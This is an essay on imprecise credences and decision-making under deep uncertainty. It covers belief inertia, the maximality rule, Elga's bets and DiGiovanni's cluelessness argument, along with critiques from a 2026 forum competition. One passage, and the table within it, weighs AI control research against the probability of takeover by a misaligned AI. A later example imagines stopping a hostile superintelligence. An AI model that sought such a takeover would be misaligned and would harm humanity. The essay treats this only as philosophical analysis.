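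Learning something can widen a person's range, so its width isn't a simple measure of how much they know. Suppose a fair coin has landed out of sight, and someone reliable tells you that it landed heads if and only if R is above 1,000. Your credence in heads was exactly 1/2, but it now matches your credence that R is above 1,000, which runs from 0.001 to 0.999. Philosophers call this dilation, and some regard it as a serious objection to imprecise credences. It seems less strange on reflection, because the news links the coin toss, which you understood, to a question you didn't understand.

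### Why total agnosticism cannot learn

A set containing every prior would resemble Norton's single degree of belief for complete ignorance and has a similar defect, even though it might seem the most agnostic choice if no prior is neutral.

The problem is easiest to see with Beta priors, which statisticians use when they don't know how often a trial succeeds. A Beta prior works like a record of imaginary trials, with a successes and b failures. After s real successes in n trials, the chance that the next trial succeeds is (a + s)/(a + b + n). When a and b are both 1, this is Laplace's rule. Now suppose our set contains every Beta prior, and we test deep-sea fish for the unknown sense without finding it.

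1. Before any tests, the chance for the first fish is a/(a + b). Some priors in the set put this as close to 0 as we like and others as close to 1, so the range is 0 to 1.
2. After ten failures, a prior with 1,000 imaginary successes and one imaginary failure still gives the next fish a chance of 1,000/1,011, or 0.99.
3. After a million failures, that prior gives only 0.001. But the set also contains a prior with a billion imaginary successes, which still gives 0.999.
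4. However many failures there are, some prior has imaginary successes that vastly outnumber them, while another has almost none. The range therefore stays at 0 to 1 forever.

Every avatar in this group learns from the evidence, but the group never agrees on anything more than it did at the start.

This problem is called belief inertia, and it is awkward for anyone who adopted imprecise credences to follow the evidence. As Vallinder explains in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, people with that motive have reason to include every credence function compatible with the evidence. Before there is any evidence, the set then includes the stubborn priors that prevent learning. Leaving them out solves the problem, but then something other than evidence has shaped the set. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* describes this as a dilemma for people who think beliefs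 should reflect only evidence. Seamus Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that a large class of imprecise credences avoids inertia, and that imprecise credences can also solve the cube factory puzzle.

Walley avoids this problem by fixing the total number of imaginary trials, a + b, which he called the strength of the prior. With a strength of 2, the number of imaginary successes can be anything between 0 and 2. The range before any tests is still 0 to 1, but after ten failures it narrows to between 0 and 2/12 (about 0.17), with Laplace's answer of 1/12 in the middle.

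| Strength of the priors | Range before any tests | After 10 failures | After 98 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.09 | 0 to 0.01 |
| 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.17 | 0 to 0.02 |
| 20 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.67 | 0 to 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.99 | 0 to 0.91 |

Walley's model also avoids a serious fault of the principle of indifference, which is that the estimate depends on how we divide the possibilities. If we divide the unknown sense into three kinds and give equal weight to each kind and to its absence, the chance that the eleventh fish has some version of it rises from 1/12 to 3/14. In Walley's model the range stays at 0 to 0.17, because the imaginary trials add up to 2 however many kinds we count.

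But the repair works only by assuming a value for the strength, which determines how quickly we learn, and our ignorance gives us no reason to choose 2 over 20. Every row of the table starts with the same total uncertainty, yet after ten failures one person thinks the sense is rare and another thinks it may be nearly universal. The priors also rule out the possibility that success never happens, since none of them gives any probability to a frequency of exactly zero. And when there are no trials to count, as with minds unlike any that people have observed, the range stays at 0 to 1.

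### The maximality rule

The bridge engineers were following what decision theorists call the maximality rule. Under this rule, one option is better than another only if it has the higher expected value on every probability function in the set. If the ranking differs between functions, neither option counts as better.

This is different from being indifferent. If the engineers were exactly indifferent between keeping $2 million and strengthening the bridge, a discount of $100,000 would lead them to strengthen it. But with their range, the work is worth $500,000 under some functions and $10 million under others, so small improvements in either option leave them undecided.

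The rule sets a high bar for ranking one option above another, so it can yield very few rankings. In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) applies it to the long-run effects of charity, which probably matter far more than the immediate effects and are almost impossible to foresee. He finds that many of the rankings of causes proposed by effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their resources, are hard to reconcile with the rule.

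### Elga's two bets

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) argues that a perfectly rational person never has imprecise credences. His argument uses two bets on the same claim. Suppose the claim is that R is above 1,000, and that someone could find out whether it is true.

- Bet A loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false.

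Someone offers you bet A and then, straight afterwards, bet B. You know in advance that both offers are coming. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5, so it would be foolish to turn both down.

No one with a precise credence would decline both bets. Bet A has a positive expected value if your credence in the claim is below 0.6, and bet B does if it is above 0.4. Every credence is below 0.6 or above 0.4, so at least one bet always has a positive expected value. But if your credence runs from 0.001 to 0.999, the expected value of each bet runs from about −$10 to about +$15. The maximality rule then allows you to decline each bet, so you can follow it at every step and still miss the guaranteed $5 from taking both.

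The natural reply is to choose a plan for both bets together. Accepting both yields $5 and declining both yields nothing, so every function in the set ranks accepting both above declining both. Someone who has turned down bet A should therefore accept bet B. Elga objects that this makes the decision about bet B depend on the earlier choice about bet A. That choice should be irrelevant if you care only about money, because bet B offers the same gains and losses either way.

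In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014), Bradley and Steele argue that Elga assumes too much about how a rational person makes a series of choices, and that someone with imprecise credences can make such choices sensibly. The philosopher Chandler shows that at least one version of the imprecise model satisfies a slightly weaker principle than Elga's, and says Elga hasn't justified the stronger one.

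These replies seem good enough to defend imprecise credences, though a person who has them must sometimes consider several decisions together, even when the outcomes of each are separate. That is inconvenient, but falsely claiming to know the odds would also have drawbacks. The bets do show that applying the maximality rule to one choice at a time can be a mistake.

### DiGiovanni's argument for suspending judgment

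DiGiovanni's 2025 essays take the problem much further. They ask how an impartial altruist should act, meaning someone who wants to do the most good for everyone their actions will ever affect, however far away in space or time. DiGiovanni later summarised the argument in three premises, which go roughly as follows:

1. To prefer action A to action B on impartial grounds, you need some reason to expect A to have better consequences overall. More exactly, you must expect that an idealised version of yourself, able to add up all the consequences, would rank A higher. It isn't enough that A follows a good rule of thumb, unless you have reason to think the rule tracks those consequences.
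2. If your understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, you have no basis for expecting A to come out better, worse or equal. You then shouldn't give either action an exact expected value, and you shouldn't force yourself to make a best guess about which is better.
3. Our understanding of the consequences is that coarse for any two actions we could compare.

He concludes that impartial altruism gives us no justification for preferring any action to any other.

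The third premise rests on two kinds of unawareness. Some outcomes have never occurred to us, and these belong in the catch-all. Others have occurred to us only in outline. For example, "humans settle other planets" covers a huge number of possible futures, some wonderful and some dreadful, and we can't list them well enough to value the description as a whole. DiGiovanni calls this coarse awareness, and it would remain a problem even if the catch-all were empty.

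DiGiovanni therefore replaces ordinary expected value with what he calls unawareness-inclusive expected value, which is a range. To find it, you would:

1. List the outcomes you can think of, and add the catch-all.
2. Divide each one into more detailed versions, and give each version a value.
3. Consider every defensible way of dividing your credence among these versions if you take the action.
4. Calculate an expected value for each way, and keep all the results.

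He applies this to research on AI control, which aims to keep AI systems from doing serious harm even if their goals conflict with ours. The figures below are among several combinations he considers plausible, though he calls the ranges they come from wild guesses. The two right-hand columns differ only in how good the future would be if well-meaning humans controlled it.

| Who shapes the long-term future | Change in probability due to the research | Value if humans would use it well | Value if humans would use it less well |
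|---|---|---|---|
| AI with goals that conflict with ours | −0.020 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Benevolent humans | +0.010 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Malevolent humans | +0.001 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Any other outcome | +0.009 | 0 | 0 |
| **Expected effect of the research** | | **+0.0058** | **−0.0122** |

The bottom row is the sum of each change multiplied by the value beside it. The research reduces the chance of an AI takeover equally under both sets of values, but it is worthwhile under one and harmful under the other. By the maximality rule, it is neither better nor worse than doing nothing.

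The example shows how sensitive the answer is to these guesses, but not that both guesses belong in the set. If we had good reason to think benevolent humans would use the future at least as well as a hostile AI, we would leave out the right-hand column, and these figures would no longer be a reason to suspend judgment. So the argument depends mostly on the claim that we have no such reasons, in this case or any other.

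DiGiovanni supports that claim partly by arguing that people notice the possibilities that interest them or that their friends discuss, so the possibilities they list are not a random sample of those that exist. The Good–Turing estimate, which predicts how often something new will turn up, only works with random draws, so it can't help here. He also rejects the argument that unforeseen benefits and harms cancel out. He argues that we have reasons to expect both but no reason to think they balance exactly.

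His other evidence is that people trying to improve the world on a large scale have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their conclusions. In one of his clearest examples, someone worried about animal suffering might persuade people to eat less beef, and then realise that many will switch to chicken. A cow provides far more meat than a chicken, so the number of animals raised for food could rise.

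In the session with Tremlett and DiGiovanni, forum member Ben West doubts that such examples show unawareness. He remembers people discussing this one, and others on DiGiovanni's list, many years ago, and thinks they knew about the risks but misjudged their size. West adds that people in effective altruism used to expect a stream of discoveries that would overturn their priorities, but have since mostly refined ideas they already had. DiGiovanni answers that knowing vaguely about a risk is coarse awareness, and that people underestimated these risks because they hadn't pictured how the harm would happen. This is a fair reply, but it makes the historical evidence harder to assess, because if having only a vague idea of a risk counts as unawareness, almost any serious misjudgement could be an example.

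DiGiovanni suspends judgment only about the sum of all an action's consequences. Other reasons for acting still apply, such as honesty, compassion and care for the people around us, so suspending judgment in his sense doesn't mean doing nothing or treating all actions as equally good.

### When to trust an intuitive estimate

If unawareness ruled out every estimate, nobody could decide what to have for lunch. DiGiovanni thinks we can reasonably be confident that a sandwich won't kill us, even though we haven't considered every way it might. He gives two conditions for trusting an intuitive judgment like this:

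- We understand the mechanisms that determine the outcome. We know roughly what bread and cheese do to a human body, and it would be arbitrary to suppose some hidden process that makes them deadly.
- We have a record of success in similar cases. People have eaten a great many sandwiches, and the surprises have usually been small.

A track record can sometimes support a judgment even when we don't understand the mechanism. The child who can't follow a forced checkmate can still bet sensibly on the player who announced it, if such announcements have usually been right. A guess about R has no comparable support, because we don't know what limits the speed of thought across all possible minds, and no one has ever made such a guess and later found out whether it was correct.

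DiGiovanni accepts that good political forecasters are impressively successful at predicting complicated events without a full account of the causes. But their questions concern familiar kinds of events over a few months or years, and he doubts that the skill carries over to a world transformed by processes nobody has seen. His conditions are useful even to someone who rejects his conclusion, because a reader can apply them to one estimate at a time.

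### Replies from the 2026 competition

In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum held a competition for critiques of the argument. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that it drew 76 essays. The judges, who included DiGiovanni and Mogensen, awarded several prizes but withheld the largest, worth up to $50,000, because no entry had significantly changed their minds.

Michael Dickens, who had argued that the greatest dangers may be ones nobody has thought of, made the shortlist with a defence of acting as if credences were precise. He points out that unawareness affects every decision. We can't prove that it affects a decision about a sandwich less than one about the distant future, because whatever we haven't thought of lies outside our picture of the world. If we trust our best guess about the sandwich anyway, he sees no principled reason to reject our best guess about the future.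 Predictability seems to him to fade gradually, from dice through politics to the far future, with no point at which guessing becomes worthless. He adds that people often have good reasons they can't state, as when mathematicians sense that a conjecture is true long before anyone proves it.

DiGiovanni agrees that the difference is one of degree, but he thinks the degree matters because a small amount of imprecision leaves most everyday comparisons unchanged and a large amount doesn't. The analogy with mathematicians also has a weakness, because their hunches are eventually proved or disproved, so we can check how often they are right. As DiGiovanni notes, we have no direct evidence that intuitions about the total consequences of an action tend to be correct.

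A related defence is that we have to choose something, and that people who use precise numbers choose better. But having to choose doesn't give us a reason for either option. A walker at an unmarked fork must go left or right, and still has no idea which path leads to the village. DiGiovanni says the second claim, that precise numbers lead to better choices, is circular when spelled out. To score two methods of deciding, we must choose test problems and decide how much weight each gets, and those weights are themselves a precise probability distribution. This answer is less convincing for ordinary forecasting, where we can see whose predictions came true.

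Another entrant accepts DiGiovanni's case against exact values but disputes the step from "no exact value" to "no best guess". That step, the entrant says, assumes that comparing two actions means adding up all their consequences. People often compare the reasons for each action instead. There is good evidence that a well-tested malaria charity saves children's lives, and nobody has named an equally strong reason for giving to an untested one. That is enough to prefer the first charity, even if we can't calculate a total for either. Similarly, we believe that the sun will rise tomorrow without first ruling out every unknown process that might stop it.

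The sunrise is a poor comparison, because it easily meets both of DiGiovanni's conditions. His answer to the rest is that having a reason for an action isn't the same as having more reason for it than against it. He claims to have shown that unknown considerations probably exist, are weighty, and point in both directions. If he is right, a single known reason can't settle the overall balance, but if he has shown only that such considerations might exist, the objection succeeds. DiGiovanni is less sure about the case against best guesses than about the case against exact values, and he named the case against best guesses as one of the most promising places to look for a mistake.

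Two of the prizewinners accepted imprecise credences but questioned what follows from them. Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, objects that the maximality rule lets any single function in the set prevent one option from counting as better. Suppose an action's expected value ranges from −1 to 99, while doing nothing is worth exactly 0. Under the rule, neither option is better, even if the upper end is raised to a million. But if a little new evidence moved the lower end from −1 to just above 0, the action would become better without qualification.

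Vinding would let one option be better than another to some degree. One formula he considers divides the difference between the midpoints of the two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. In the example this is 49/50, so the action is better to a degree of 0.98.

Jesse Clifton, the third judge, pointed out that this formula has its own problem, since adding the same background events to both options can reverse the result. Vinding gives an example with four probability functions.

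| | Expected values on the four functions | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 1, −1, −1, −1 | −1 to 1 |
| Option B | 0, 0, 0, −2 | −2 to 0 |
| Background events | −1, −1, 1, 1 | −1 to 1 |
| A with the background | 0, −2, 0, 0 | −2 to 0 |
| B with the background | −1, −1, 1, −1 | −1 to 1 |

Option A has the higher midpoint when we count only what the options affect, but option B does once we include events that neither affects. Vinding thinks this reversal may be acceptable, and less bad than what the maximality rule implies. But it is hard to accept in a measure that is supposed to show which action does more good. DiGiovanni has some sympathy with the complaint about vetoes, but thinks the ends of the ranges are so vague in practice that nobody could say which midpoint is higher. Vinding's point about the veto doesn't depend on any one formula, and anyone who relies on the maximality rule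 should at least check whether the function that differs from the rest belongs in the set.

Thornley (2026), in *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, shows that even if the maximality rule is correct, tossing a coin between two gambles can beat a safe option that neither gamble beats alone. Suppose your credence in some claim ranges from below 0.01 to above 0.99. You can take a gamble that saves 100 lives if the claim is true, take one that saves 100 lives if it is false, or save one life for certain. Neither gamble beats saving the one life on every probability function in your set, so the rule doesn't favour either of them. But tossing a fair coin to choose between the gambles saves 50 lives in expectation whatever the probability of the claim, so it beats saving the one life on every function.

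Tossing the coin replaces a question you know nothing about with one whose odds you know. Thornley shows that, under fairly standard assumptions, for any option that isn't best on at least one function, some random mixture of options is better. He infers that we should choose an option that is uniquely best on some function, which we can do by picking one function from the set and maximising expected value with it.

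This refutes the claim that a set of probabilities can never favour one action over another, but it's less clear how much it helps in practice. Thornley proposed a quick test for spotting options that aren't best on any probability function, but withdrew it after a reader found an error. Clifton objects that being best on one function is very weak support, since the same option may be terrible on others. Thornley also wrote that his rule brings us almost back to ordinary expected value. He later agreed that this may be an overstatement, since his rule allows a different function for each decision, while someone with precise credences must use the same one every time.

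The remaining question is where trustworthy guesses end. In his shortlisted entry, Jim Buhler imagines a train that passes through a series of decisions, each a little less clear than the last. At the first station, you can decline to press a button that would certainly wipe out humanity. Almost everyone who thinks extinction would be bad stays on past this station. Further on, you must stop a hostile superintelligent AI from trying to wipe out humanity, though a failed attack might leave people better prepared for the next one. Much later, you try to persuade a government to take nuclear war more seriously, which might also make its rivals more nervous. Buhler suspects that trustworthy guesses end before any decision people really face, but admits that he can't say where.

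DiGiovanni's criterion is that a comparison is past the border when it depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in details we don't know. This is reasonable, and a vague border can still have clear cases on each side. But the criterion doesn't establish that every real decision is past the border, which his third premise requires. To show that, he would have to look at particular decisions and find that each one depends on an arbitrary choice.

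He doesn't think the border is fixed. In the session with Tremlett and DiGiovanni, he says that enough information about the universe and good enough models of it could make some comparisons possible, though he expects both to be very hard to get. When asked, he guesses that people are getting slightly better at predicting the long term, mainly because they can now watch AI advance and so can see better than earlier generations what may shape the distant future.
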